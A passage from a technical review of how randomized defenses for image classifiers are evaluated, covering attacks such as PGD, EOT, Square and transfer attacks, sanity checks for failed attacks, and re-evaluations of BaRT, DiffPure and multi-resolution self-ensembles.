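AutoAttack can still work against simple randomness. Boytsov and colleagues built a defense that picks one of three networks with different architectures for each prediction. One such defense kept 64% accuracy under ordinary PGD but 29% under AutoAttack with EOT. The three networks averaged about the same accuracy, 30%, when PGD attacked each one separately. EOT's 20 samples per step almost always include all three networks. A sequence of 14 random transformations has far more possible draws, and the gradients vary more between draws.

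### Sweeping the attack's settings and plotting the loss

The easiest checks vary one setting at a time. Besides the number of steps and random draws, the evaluator should vary the perturbation budget, because we know what a successful attack can achieve when the budget is large enough. At 128/255, an attacker can turn every photograph into the same uniform grey. A classifier can't tell identical images apart, so its accuracy on a test set with ten equally common classes would be 10%. An attack that leaves accuracy above 10% at that budget is definitely failing.

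Boytsov and colleagues applied this check to classifiers preceded by a small image-cleaning network, or front end. As the budget grew, accuracy fell much more slowly than it did for adversarially trained networks, and it did not reach zero even when the attacker could change every colour value by its full range. BaRT's accuracy also fell slowly, but its published sweep stopped near 32/255, a budget too small to erase the picture, so the sweep cannot show whether the defense was robust or the attack failed.

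Plotting the loss around an image can show why an attack is stuck. The evaluator picks two directions, such as the attack's gradient direction and a random one, moves the image along both in small steps, and records the loss at each point. PGD can follow a smooth slope. On a surface full of narrow spikes, however, the gradient describes only the nearest spike, so a step of normal size can land where that gradient no longer applies.

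When each point in a plot of a random defense's loss surface uses new draws, the surface will look rough even if the average loss is smooth. Plotting the surface once with fixed draws and once with an average over many draws shows whether the randomness is the cause. If the roughness disappears in the average, it comes from the randomness, and more draws should help the attack. Any roughness that remains with fixed draws must come from the transformations or the network, and EOT may not fix it.

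### Fixing the random seed

An evaluator can also remove the randomness by resetting the random number generator to the same seed before every prediction. This makes the defense a deterministic classifier, so the attacker doesn't need to average over random draws, and AutoAttack can safely stop at the first error.

The fixed version should be at least as easy to attack. Let c(δ, θ) be 1 if the defense labels an image correctly with perturbation δ and draw θ, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

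$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\min_\delta\, c(\delta,\theta)\Big] \;\le\; \min_\delta\, \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[c(\delta,\theta)\big].$$

When the transformation's random draw is fixed, the attacker knows it and can choose a different perturbation for each draw, whereas against the random version one perturbation has to work for all draws. So if an attack leaves higher accuracy on the fixed version, averaged over several seeds, than on the random one, it is failing on the fixed version. If it leaves much lower accuracy on the fixed version, the randomness may really make the images harder to attack, or it may only be hindering this particular attack.

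Lucas and colleagues tried this on DiffPure, the diffusion-based defense, using AutoAttack's version of PGD on CIFAR-10. They also tested versions that cycled through a small number of seeds:

| Version of DiffPure | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| One fixed seed | 67% |
| Two seeds in turn | 83% |
| Fully random | 88% |

With three seeds, accuracy already matched that of the fully random version. Lucas and colleagues note that 67% is about three-quarters of 88%, and conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from denoising rather than randomness.

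Later evidence makes that conclusion doubtful. The evaluation that used the full gradient through the diffusion model reduced the accuracy of the random version of DiffPure to 46.8%. If the two tests used comparable models, then by the inequality, the true accuracy with a typical fixed seed is also at most 46.8%, so the 67% was at least 20 points too high. In that case, the attack was failing on the deterministic version too, and its results can't show how much of the robustness comes from denoising and how much from randomness.

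The jump from 67% to 83% is also suspicious because it came from adding a single noise pattern. An attacker who knows both seeds can compute both gradients at every step and average them exactly. If that attack brought accuracy back down to about 67%, the extra 16 points would have come from a weak attack. If accuracy stayed near 83%, the two patterns would seem to require different perturbations. An evaluator can repeat this test with three, five and ten seeds to see where exact averaging stops working.

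Lucas and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a random defense also publish a deterministic version for testing. The deterministic version allows a more direct check, which they call a subspace grid-sweep. The full space of perturbations to a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, too many to search exhaustively, but a slice with one to six dimensions is manageable. The evaluator tests a grid of points within the slice, runs PGD inside the same slice, and compares the results. A grid with six dimensions and nine values per dimension has 531,441 points.

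They demonstrated this on k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defense that keeps only the largest activations in each layer. The grid found 95% of the images that any method showed to be vulnerable, while one run of PGD found only 63%. On an undefended network, the figures were 98% and 92%. With 20 restarts, PGD found 91% of the vulnerable images on the defended network and all of them on the undefended one. A grid covers only a tiny part of the space, so finding nothing there is only weak evidence of robustness. But any adversarial example that the grid finds and PGD misses is direct evidence that the gradient is misleading.

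### Transfer attacks that beat white-box attacks

A white-box attacker can use any perturbation that an attacker without access to the defense could use. If examples made on a different model fool the defense more often than the white-box attack does, the white-box attack has missed some adversarial examples. A transfer attack is therefore one of the clearest tests for a failed white-box attack, and it needs no new theory or special software.

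The front ends that Boytsov and colleagues studied show how much a failed attack can overstate robustness. They trained each front end for at most an epoch at a very low learning rate, so it barely changed the image. It was fully differentiable but still masked the gradient almost completely. One of their CIFAR-10 defenses picked at random among three networks, each combining a front end with a classifier that had been adversarially trained at a small budget. At 8/255, this defense kept 90.8% accuracy against AutoAttack's random mode with Square added. Its accuracy fell to 18.2% on adversarial examples that the researchers made by attacking the classifiers without their front ends.

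Randomness also disabled the check that would have revealed the masked gradients. On a single network of the same kind, gradient attacks left 92.4% accuracy and Square reduced it to 41.0%, which exposes the masking. On the random version, Square reduced accuracy only from 92.4% to 90.8%. A defense that combines masked gradients with even a little randomness can therefore withstand the whole suite of attacks.

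The same warning sign appears in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a network whose units behave like coupled oscillators with random starting states. On CIFAR-10, the network has 86.8% accuracy on clean images and 76.6% under AutoAttack's random mode at 8/255. The paper claims a 5.3-point improvement over DiffPure, which scored 71.3% in the same mode.

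They also ran several checks, and most looked reassuring. As PGD went from 10 to 20, 50 and 100 steps, accuracy fell from 79.8% to 77.9%, 76.5% and 76.1%. The black-box Square attack left accuracy at 81.8%, so it was weaker than white-box PGD, as it should be. But adversarial examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50, with no knowledge of the defense, lowered accuracy to 70.6%, which is 5.5 points below where PGD had levelled off.

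Habibi and colleagues report this openly and say that stronger adaptive attacks may lower accuracy further. The problem still undermines their comparison with DiffPure, whose 71.3% is also far above the 46.8% measured under a better attack. The 5.3-point lead is therefore the difference between two loose upper bounds on robust accuracy. A natural next attack would start PGD from the transferred examples instead of random points, since the transferred examples are already past the obstacle that stopped the white-box search.

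### Planting adversarial examples

All of these checks depend on spotting something odd in the results. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, designed a test with a known answer. They modify the defended model so that every image certainly has an adversarial example, then see whether the attack finds it. They compare this with a unit test in software, which checks one component on a problem whose solution the programmer already knows. For each test image x, the procedure is:

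1. Sample random "inner" points close to x, and random "boundary" points exactly ε away from it.
2. Pass all of them through the defended network up to its last layer, and record the features that the last layer would receive.
3. Train a new last layer with two outputs to separate the inner points from the boundary points. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this image.
4. Run the original attack on the modified network, starting from x. Every boundary point is now an adversarial example within the budget.
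5. Try about as many random points within the budget as the attack used, to see how easy the problem is.

The score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 0.95. The test leaves most of the defended network unchanged, including whatever makes its gradients hard to use, so an attack that fails the test probably can't be trusted on the original defense.

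They applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defenses, and 11 of the evaluations failed. One scored 0.04, meaning the attack missed a planted example on 96% of images. The low score led the researchers to a mistake in the evaluation code, which had left the network's batch-normalization layers in training mode, so the model changed during the attack. Fixing this and increasing the PGD steps from 20 to 75 raised the score to 1.0, and the defense's accuracy under attack fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

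The boundary points must be hard enough to reach that random guessing fails, but not so isolated that a good attack fails too. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and relaxing it until the attack succeeds almost every time. The evaluator then compares the attack's success rate with that of random guessing. If the gap is small, the test was too easy to prove anything. This happened with one of the two flawed evaluations that passed, where random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time.

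The other flawed evaluation passed the test even though it attacked the label the network predicted instead of the correct one. On images the network already misclassified, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The test missed this error because the modified network always labels the starting image correctly. Passing is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a sound evaluation. Four attacks that broke their defenses also scored below 0.95, so a failed test doesn't settle whether the defense is robust. Their scores suggest that even stronger attacks exist.

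A random-transformation defense needs an adapted version of the test, because a point's features change with every draw, and a boundary point that is adversarial under one draw may not be under the next. The simplest solution is to fix the random seed and run the test on the resulting deterministic defense. To test whether the attack also works despite the randomness, the evaluator can train the new layer on features from many draws and keep only the planted examples that the full decision rule still misclassifies on new draws.

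### Ensemble everything everywhere

One defense illustrates most of these checks. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) paired random changes to the input with an unusual way of combining predictions. At a budget of 8/255, it reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The CIFAR-100 result was about five points above the best published model, even though the defense used no adversarial training.

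The defense makes four copies of each 32×32 image and resizes them to 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, then back to 32. It adds random noise to each copy after each resizing, shifts the copy by up to three pixels, and slightly changes its contrast and colour. It then stacks the copies into one input with 12 colour channels instead of three, which a single network classifies. The design was inspired by the human eye, which makes small involuntary movements and sees less detail away from the centre of its field of view.

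The second part is a "self-ensemble". Fort and Lakshminarayanan noticed that an attack on the network's final output often left its intermediate layers unaffected, so an image of a dog altered to be classified as a car still produced dog-like features halfway through the network. They trained a simple classifier on each intermediate layer and combined the predictions. But those attacks targeted only one layer at a time, so the observation is weaker evidence than it may seem. When the researchers attacked an intermediate layer directly, the accuracy of its classifier fell to zero. An adaptive attacker would target all the layers together.

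CrossMax, their method of combining predictions, limits how much any one member can influence the result. It first subtracts each member's highest logit from all of that member's logits. It then subtracts, for each class, the highest remaining value among the members. Finally, it takes the median for each class, or the third-highest value when the members are layers of one network. In this made-up example with three networks, an attacker has fooled one of them badly:

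| | Dog | Cat |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | 4 | 1 |
| Network B | 3 | 1 |
| Network C (fooled) | 0 | 10 |
| Mean of logits | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| CrossMax | 0 | −2 |

The mean gives "cat" because one extreme logit outweighs two correct predictions, while CrossMax still gives "dog". The idea comes from Vickrey auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, so a single extreme bid can't set the price.

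The same property interferes with the gradient. In the example, the CrossMax scores depend only on network B's preference for "dog" over "cat", so the attacker's gradient contains no information about network A. If the noise in the next draw makes network A easier to fool, the gradient then depends only on A. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe this as a "cat-and-mouse-like setup for the attacker" and count it as a strength. This switching makes adversarial examples harder to find, but doesn't remove any of them.

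### What the original evaluation missed

Fort and Lakshminarayanan evaluated the final defense with AutoAttack's random mode, usually on 128 images but on 512 for the main CIFAR-100 results. With 128 images, an accuracy of 72% has a margin of error of about eight points. They did not tune the attack to the defense, "for fairness" to the models on the public leaderboard. A new defense needs an attack designed for it, even though treating every model alike makes sense for a leaderboard.

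In their table, the accuracy after AutoAttack's two attacks is lower than the headline accuracy. This is another warning sign, because it would make no sense for a deterministic network.

| Model | After both attacks | Headline accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noisy multi-resolution input only | 21.9% | 41.4% |
| CIFAR-10, full defense | 68.8% | 71.9% |
| CIFAR-100, full defense | 37.3% | 48.2% |

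The lower figures probably differ from the headline figures for the same reason as in the Imagenette defense. They count an image as lost after a single error, while the headline figures come from classifying the saved images again. For the first model in the table, nearly half of the images that appeared to survive had been misclassified at least once during the attack. The lead on CIFAR-100 depends on which figure is used, because the best earlier model's 42.7% lies between the two. Neither figure is a good estimate of robustness, because the attack stopped improving each perturbation at its first success.

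The paper's other main argument was that attacks on the defended network produced changes people could recognize, such as a pear divided into two apples, instead of meaningless noise. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a model whose attacks usually look interpretable will also be robust. But their own experiments weaken this argument, because attacks on ordinary, undefended classifiers also produced recognizable pictures once the attacks included noise, random shifts and several resolutions. The defense has these features built in, so recognizable perturbations may come from averaging over noise and shifts rather than from robustness.

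### Running the checks

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, re-evaluated the defense and found severe problems with its gradients. The loss surface was spiky, so small steps could change the loss abruptly. On the test with planted adversarial examples, the attack found one in only 60% of cases, far below the 95% pass rate that Zimmermann and colleagues require.

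To get around CrossMax, the evaluators used a transfer attack. They replaced CrossMax with a plain mean of the predictions, made adversarial examples on that version, and tested them on the real defense. In the example above, a mean would give the attacker gradients from all three networks at every step. Unlike BPDA, this attack uses the mean in the forward pass as well as the backward pass. Using a substitute in the forward pass had ruined attacks on other defenses, so testing the examples on the real defense is essential.

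In the 2025 revision of their paper, successively stronger attacks at 8/255 give the following accuracies on CIFAR-10:

$$61.8\% \;\to\; 54.0\% \;\to\; 32.6\% \;\to\; 27.5\% \;\to\; 11.3\%.$$

Several of these results could have been mistaken for the final one. The drop from 32.6% to 27.5% was small enough to suggest that few adversarial examples were left to find, but the next drop more than halved the remaining accuracy. An evaluator who stopped before it would have reported 27.5%. The 11.3% is still an upper bound on robust accuracy, but it is low enough to rule out the robustness that Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed for a defense of this kind.

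### The attack that broke its own limit

The first version of the re-evaluation, from November 2024, wrongly reported accuracy near zero. Fort (2025) explains in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the attack ran PGD for up to 20 rounds, each starting from the result of the one before. The code kept the image within 8/255 of each round's starting point, when it should have kept it within 8/255 of the original photograph.

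The perturbation could therefore grow by another 8/255 in every round:

$$\|x^{(r)} - x^{(r-1)}\|_\infty \le \epsilon \quad\Rightarrow\quad \|x^{(r)} - x\|_\infty \le r\,\epsilon.$$

When Fort reran the code, the largest change was 8/255 after one round, 15.8/255 after two, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. After 20 rounds it could reach 160/255. That is more than enough to turn any photograph grey, so accuracy near zero would be unsurprising.

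Fort found the error while trying to reproduce the attack with separate code that tracked the size of the perturbation. Jie Zhang, the first author, confirmed it by email on December 10, 2024, and Florian Tramèr, the senior author, acknowledged it publicly two days later. The revised paper describes the bug and thanks Fort for finding it.

None of the earlier checks would have caught this. They look for attacks that are too weak, and an attack that exceeds its budget looks strong. It would even find planted examples more easily. Zhang and colleagues now use two separate scripts, one to generate the adversarial images and the other to check them and measure accuracy. The second script has to compare each saved image with the original photograph and confirm that

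$$\max_i\,|x_{\mathrm{adv},i} - x_i| \le \epsilon,$$

with every colour value still between 0 and 1. Because this check uses only the finished images, a mistake in the attack's own bookkeeping can't hide a violation.

Sharing well-tested attack code would prevent some of these mistakes. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) attribute unreliable evaluations partly to unverified implementations and unequal computing budgets. Their AttackBench benchmark ranks implementations of gradient-based attacks under identical conditions. This can help an evaluator choose a sound version of PGD, but the faulty code here already had one. The error was in the loop around it, which the evaluators had written for this defense.

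Fort also defended the method itself. A stronger version, which used predictions from all 54 layers of a ResNet-152, kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under adaptive attacks that respected the limit. Fort called this result preliminary and contrasted it with the near-zero figure from the faulty code and the simpler demonstration model that Zhang and colleagues had attacked. The result supports the narrower claim that the defense provides some robustness. But the accuracy is less than half of the 48% in the original paper, and the result comes from the defense's own developer, who may not have used the strongest available attack.

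Fort's other argument is that some successful attacks shouldn't count. In a lecture, Fort showed the audience two altered images and a short list of labels. The audience mostly chose the same wrong labels as the model, seeing a road instead of a house and mountains instead of the sea. If a perturbation changes what people see, calling the model's answer an error is questionable, even at 8/255. But two images and a short list of labels can't show how often this happens. A proper test would show people a random sample of successful attacks alongside the unaltered originals, with all 100 labels available, and count how many of the model's errors people share only after the attack.

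## Comparing the remaining robustness with other defenses

The value of 6.3% or 29.9% accuracy under attack depends on how accurate other defenses remain at the same perturbation budget. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes BaRT as "even more effective than adversarial training", but the original tests compared it with an adversarially trained network that had hardly any protection. Sitawarin and colleagues made a fairer comparison, using their tuned defense, their strongest attack and better baselines.

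### The 2022 comparison

Sitawarin and colleagues compared the defense with two adversarially trained networks, one trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues and the other with TRADES, a 2019 variant. TRADES trains the network to classify unaltered images correctly and, as a separate goal, to give similar outputs for an image and its attacked version. The perturbation budget was 16/255 on Imagenette and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

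| Defense | Imagenette, clean | Imagenette, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4% | 0.0% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 78.3% | 37.1% | 81.9% | 45.3% |
| Adversarial training (TRADES) | 87.4% | 33.2% | 81.3% | 46.9% |
| Tuned random transformations | 89.0% | 6.3% | 81.1% | 29.9% |

On CIFAR-10, all three defenses have nearly the same clean accuracy, but random transformations are 15 to 17 points less accurate than the other two under attack. On Imagenette, random transformations have the highest clean accuracy, only 1.6 points above TRADES, but are 27 points less accurate than TRADES under attack.

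The real gap may be wider, because an attack on a random defense is more likely to miss adversarial examples than PGD is on an ordinary network.

Adversarial training has also improved a lot since those two methods appeared. On RobustBench's public leaderboard, the top CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 8/255 has 93.7% accuracy on clean images and 73.7% under attack. That entry dates from 2024, and *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 networks in this category and found none newer.

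The 73.7% is only a rough comparison. The leading network is very large, and its developers trained it with 300 million extra synthetic images, while Sitawarin and colleagues put their CIFAR-10 defense in front of a small 20-layer ResNet. A bigger network and more data might improve the random-transformation defense too.

### Adversarially training the random defense

A defender can combine random transformations with adversarial training. Sitawarin and colleagues used their new attack to adversarially train the network that classifies the transformed images, and called the result AdvRT. The training attack took 50 steps per image, five times the usual number, and each step was an eighth of the perturbation budget.

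On CIFAR-10, the combination raised accuracy under attack from 29.9% to 41.3% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4 points. On Imagenette, it raised accuracy under attack from 6.3% to 8.7%. The paper's abstract reports "a large robustness gain" without naming a dataset, but that description fits only the CIFAR-10 result. The introduction describes the combination as ineffective.

The failure on Imagenette probably occurred because the training attack was too weak. The full attack needs more than 1,000 steps there, and a version without momentum had lowered accuracy by only nine points after 50 steps. AggMo probably made the training attack somewhat stronger, but many of the resulting images may still not have fooled the network. Other researchers had also found that networks trained against a weak attack, the fast gradient sign method, learned to resist it, but stronger attacks still fooled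 them.

On CIFAR-10, ordinary EOT had already come within four points of the full attack, so 50 steps were probably much closer to enough.

Training with a longer attack might work on Imagenette, but Sitawarin and colleagues lacked the compute to try it and didn't expect it to scale to realistic settings. A 1,000-step attack with their usual ten random draws per step would take 10,000 gradients per training image in each epoch, compared with ten for ordinary adversarial training with a ten-step attack.

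Even the CIFAR-10 result gives little support for using random transformations. AdvRT's 41.3% is four points below the 45.3% that adversarial training reached without transformations, and its clean accuracy is also slightly lower. Adding the transformations seems to have made an adversarially trained network worse, although a stronger training attack might have closed the gap.

### What each kind of transformation contributes

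Sitawarin and colleagues built some defenses from a single group of transformations. Their full results show which groups keep any accuracy on their own against attacks that used 200 steps and 20 draws per step.

| Group used alone | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Noise injection | 80.9% | 8.4% |
| Lossy compression | 83.6% | 3.6% |
| Geometric changes (crops, flips, swirls) | 88.4% | 0.8% |
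| Colour-space changes | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| Blurring | 97.3% | 0.0% |
| Edge detection | 97.6% | 0.0% |
| Stylization (brightness, sharpening and similar) | 98.3% | 0.0% |

Only the three transformation groups that reduced clean accuracy the most kept any accuracy under attack, and among them, the more a group reduced clean accuracy, the more accuracy it kept under attack. Sitawarin and colleagues thought the accuracy of these three would probably also fall to zero under a longer attack.

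Combining groups of transformations made the attack much slower, and this accounted for most of the added robustness. With the same number of steps and draws as the attacks on single groups, an attack using the linear loss and skip gradients left the tuned defense with 59.6% accuracy, seven times the accuracy that noise alone kept. Part of the difference may come from the optimizer, because the attacks on single groups used Adam and this one used plain PGD. But the full attack, with momentum and far more steps, reduced the combined defense's accuracy to 6.3%, less than noise alone kept after 200 steps.

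Longer sequences also reduce clean accuracy. In *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) ran BaRT on CIFAR-10 with one, five and ten transformations per image, and clean accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.3% and then 92.5%. They used Big Transfer networks pretrained on larger image collections. In the earlier reconstruction by Mahmood and colleagues, BaRT reached only 70.5% on the same dataset. The choice of network can therefore affect clean accuracy more than the number of transformations does.

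### Protection through errors

Gao and colleagues use invariance to explain the link between clean accuracy and robustness. A network F is invariant to a defense if it gives an image x the same label under every random transformation t, so that F(t(x)) = F(x). The defender wants this invariance on clean images, so they train the network on transformed ones. But if the network is completely invariant, the defense makes it no harder to attack.

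The appendix to their paper contains an example in which every image is a single number. One class is centered on −1 and the other on +1, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier uses only the sign. The defense adds a random number with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker can shift each image by 1. The last column below follows from their formulas.

| Stage | Clean accuracy | Still correct after the attack, among images correct before it | Still correct after the attack, among all images |
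|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Defense added | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Classifier retrained on defended images | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Majority vote over many draws added | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness as in the third column, where the defense seems to help until retraining and voting undo the gain. Accuracy under attack, as a share of all images, never changes. The defense looks more robust in this example only because it misclassifies some images before any attack. This fits their broader conclusion that such defenses appear robust because they introduce errors, and that adversarial training is different because it doesn't do so on purpose.

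Their Imagenette experiment tested this idea with up to six of BaRT's transformations (noise, two kinds of blur, swirl, colour reduction and FFT perturbation). The attack worked less well before the network was trained on transformed images than afterwards, when it succeeded on nearly every image. Training raised clean accuracy to more than 90%, but most of the protection disappeared before clean accuracy recovered, so stopping the training early didn't give both high clean accuracy and strong protection.

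The results for Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 are less one-sided. With a noise standard deviation of 0.5, no targeted attack succeeded against the untrained network, but its clean accuracy was 12.3%, barely better than the 10% expected from guessing. Training raised clean accuracy to 71.1% and the attack's success rate to 18.1%. With much weaker noise (0.12), the trained network had 83.6% clean accuracy and the attack succeeded on 63.1% of images. Stronger noise still made the attack less successful after training.

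Some of that robustness may reflect a failure of the attack, which took only 100 steps and used no momentum. But there is also reason to expect some real robustness. In the one-number example, perfect invariance brings back the original classifier, whereas training a real network on noisy images produces a different one. For the network to ignore strong noise, its output has to change slowly around each image, which should also reduce the effect of small perturbations. The 29.9% that the tuned defense kept on CIFAR-10, where an ordinary network kept nothing, may have a similar cause.

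### The case for BaRT

Rathbun and colleagues judge BaRT more favourably, counting it among the few defenses that still show robustness against attacks designed for them. They cite an accuracy of 29% on CIFAR-10, but that figure belongs to the defense that Sitawarin and colleagues tuned, and the same evaluation found 6.3% on Imagenette. But Rathbun and colleagues also attacked BaRT themselves, keeping its non-differentiable transformations. They object that the attack by Sitawarin and colleagues works only on a version without those transformations.

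Their attack, the Momentum Iterative Method over Expectation (MIME), averages gradients over ten draws per step and adds momentum. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). It also includes two networks trained with "friendly" adversarial training, which stops each training attack soon after it succeeds.

| Defense | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the best attack listed |
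|---|---|---|
| BaRT, 1 transformation | 98.4% | 3.4% |
| BaRT, 5 transformations | 95.3% | 15.0% |
| BaRT, 10 transformations | 92.5% | 43.5% |
| ResNet-164, adversarially trained | 81.9% | 52.0% |
| Vision transformer, adversarially trained | 92.4% | 25.0% |

The best argument for BaRT is the comparison with the vision transformer. The two have the same clean accuracy, but BaRT with ten transformations keeps 18 percentage points more accuracy under attack. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small images in 200 classes, BaRT with five transformations keeps 11% accuracy under attack, and the adversarially trained transformer keeps 2%.

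However, the attack on BaRT was weak. It took only ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. If the steps were signed, as is usual, all ten had to move a colour value in the same direction for it to reach the edge of the budget, which is unlikely when gradients are noisy. As the paper describes it, the attack also treats every transformation as the identity in the backward pass. On Sitawarin and colleagues' reimplementation of BaRT, that shortcut left accuracy 11 points higher than their best attack did.

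The paper contains evidence of this weakness. In a separate comparison of attacks, BaRT scores 8.2% with five transformations and 23.2% with ten, apparently against a stronger version of MIME. The 23.2% is slightly below the vision transformer's result, so BaRT no longer has an advantage at equal clean accuracy.

### Combining BaRT with other defenses

Rathbun and colleagues were mainly interested in BaRT as one member of a group. Adversarial examples made against one defense often failed against another. Those made against BaRT with one transformation, for example, fooled the adversarially trained transformer only 0.8% of the time. A defender could exploit this by choosing at random which defense classifies each image. The best probabilities λ solve

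$$\max_{\lambda}\ \min_{a}\ \sum_{d} \lambda_d\, r_{d,a},$$

where r is the accuracy of defense d against attack a. Suppose there are two defenses, and each scores 0% against its own attack and 90% against the other's. Choosing between them with equal probability gives 45% against either attack.

This resembles Gao and colleagues' suggestion that future research use randomness to choose between independent ways of solving a task, so that an attack on one doesn't carry over to the rest. The network can then perform well on each without having to ignore the randomness.

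On CIFAR-10, Rathbun and colleagues combined seven defenses, including BaRT with one and with five transformations. They left out the ten-transformation version because attacking it took too much computation. Choosing a single defense per image gave 56.4% accuracy under the most effective attack they tried, and letting up to four vote gave 62.9%, with 93.7% clean accuracy. The best single defense, the adversarially trained ResNet, had 45% accuracy in this test.

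The 62.9% depends on how well an attacker can fool several defenses at once. In the two-defense example, a single perturbation that fooled both would reduce accuracy from 45% to zero. Rathbun and colleagues ran joint attacks on at most two of the seven defenses at a time. A joint attack they ran on three undefended networks left one of them, a spiking neural network, with 45.5% accuracy, while an ordinary attack on a spiking network trained the same way left 1.6%. The joint attack was therefore missing many adversarial examples even without a defense.

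The best probabilities for picking one defense per image show the same problem. Under them, two spiking networks with almost no robustness of their own together handle 36% of the images, and BaRT with five transformations handles another 24%. An attacker who could fool all three at once would remove most of the combination's advantage over the adversarially trained ResNet.

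## Testing against attackers who can only query the model

Most of the attacks described so far need the network's gradients, which an attacker can compute only with a copy of the network. A company that runs a classifier on its own servers can keep the network secret and only answer queries. Random defenses often look strong in this setting because the randomness interferes with what the attacker measures.

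### Attacking without gradients

A score-based attack sends images to the model and uses the score returned for every class. A label-only attack uses only the winning class, and usually needs thousands of queries where a score-based attack may need dozens. A transfer attack sends images that already fool a substitute network.

The standard score-based attack is Square, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack. At each step it changes a random square patch of the image and checks whether the margin f fell, where the margin is the correct class's score minus the highest wrong score. If it fell, the attack keeps the change. For a proposed change u of size μ, the attacker needs the sign of f(x + μu) − f(x). But a random defense transforms the two images differently, so as Ali, Azad and colleagues (2025), in *Random transformations to improve mitigation of query-based black-box attacks*, point out,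 the attacker measures

$$f\big(t_1(x+\mu u)\big) - f\big(t_2(x)\big).$$

The two images are nearly identical, so the true difference is tiny, but the transformations t₁ and t₂ may differ a lot. Other attacks estimate a gradient by dividing the measured difference by μ, which also magnifies the noise.

Suppose a useful change lowers the margin by 0.01, and the defense's randomness gives each measured margin a standard deviation of 0.1. If the noise is bell-shaped, an attacker who queries each image r times and averages the answers makes the right decision with probability

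$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.01\,\sqrt{r}}{0.1\,\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 53% for one query, 59% for ten, 76% for 100 and 99% for 1,000. Enough repeats recover the answer, but they may cost more queries than the service allows.

Square has another weakness against random defenses because it stores the margin of the best image so far and doesn't measure it again. If a lucky draw makes the stored margin too low, Square rejects real improvements and gets stuck. An attacker who knows about the randomness can avoid this by measuring the stored image again from time to time.

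### BaRT against a substitute network

BaRT's developers ran only white-box attacks. In 2020, Mahmood and colleagues tested it against attackers without access to the network. They used transfer attacks and left out query-only attacks, because earlier work suggested that even a little randomness defeats query-only attacks.

Their stronger attacker discards the training images' labels and queries BaRT for new ones, then trains a small substitute with four convolutional layers on the results. The attacker then shifts every image slightly in a direction that affects the substitute's output, adds the shifted copies to the collection and queries BaRT again. The collection doubles each round, so four rounds starting from 50,000 CIFAR-10 images require labels for 400,000 images. After that, the attacker can attack any number of images without further training queries.

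Mahmood and colleagues ran six gradient attacks on the substitute. The table shows results for the one that worked best on the undefended networks, an untargeted attack with momentum. Fashion-MNIST images are grey, which rules out two of BaRT's ten groups of transformations, so the longest sequence for that dataset has eight transformations.

| Transformations per image | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, attacked |
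|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | 25.9% | 93.6% | 11.1% |
| 1 | 85.7% | 39.8% | 90.4% | 33.9% |
| 4 | 75.1% | 44.3% | 82.9% | 38.4% |
| 6 | – | – | 78.2% | 41.7% |
| 7 | 61.1% | 42.6% | – | – |
| 8 | – | – | 71.4% | 36.5% |
| 10 | 48.7% | 38.2% | – | – |

BaRT raised accuracy under attack by 12 to 18 points on CIFAR-10 and by 23 to 31 points on Fashion-MNIST. The longest sequence of transformations was never the most robust, and on CIFAR-10 it also lowered clean accuracy by 44 points.

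With ten transformations, many of BaRT's errors had little to do with the attack. Carlini–Wagner examples hardly transferred, and the undefended CIFAR-10 network classified 98.6% of them correctly, but BaRT classified only 58.1% correctly. Under the momentum attack, when the attacker had 1% of the training images, the undefended network's accuracy was 79.3% and BaRT's was 46.8%. The two were about equally accurate when the attacker had half or three-quarters of the images, and BaRT was clearly more accurate only when the attacker had all of them.

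These results are mainly of historical interest. Rathbun and colleagues later avoided most of the loss in clean accuracy by using better networks. The four-layer substitute is also a weak imitation of the ResNet-56 used with BaRT on CIFAR-10. A transfer test today should use a larger substitute, train it on transformed images, and query the defended model several times per image to find the most common label.

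### Random crops and rotations

Ali and colleagues ran the kind of query attack that the 2020 test left out. To adversarially trained networks they added one random transformation at prediction time, either a crop that kept at least 80% of the image and was resized to full size, or a rotation of up to 10 degrees in either direction. They compared these with Random Noise Defense, which adds Gaussian noise to the image. They ran the Square attack for 10,000 steps, averaging ten queries per step, or 100,000 queries per image, with a perturbation budget of 12.75/255.

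| Accuracy under attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 32.2% | 9.8% | 8.6% |
| With random noise | 53.5% | 18.1% | 14.8% |
| With random crops | 53.5% | 27.5% | 16.4% |
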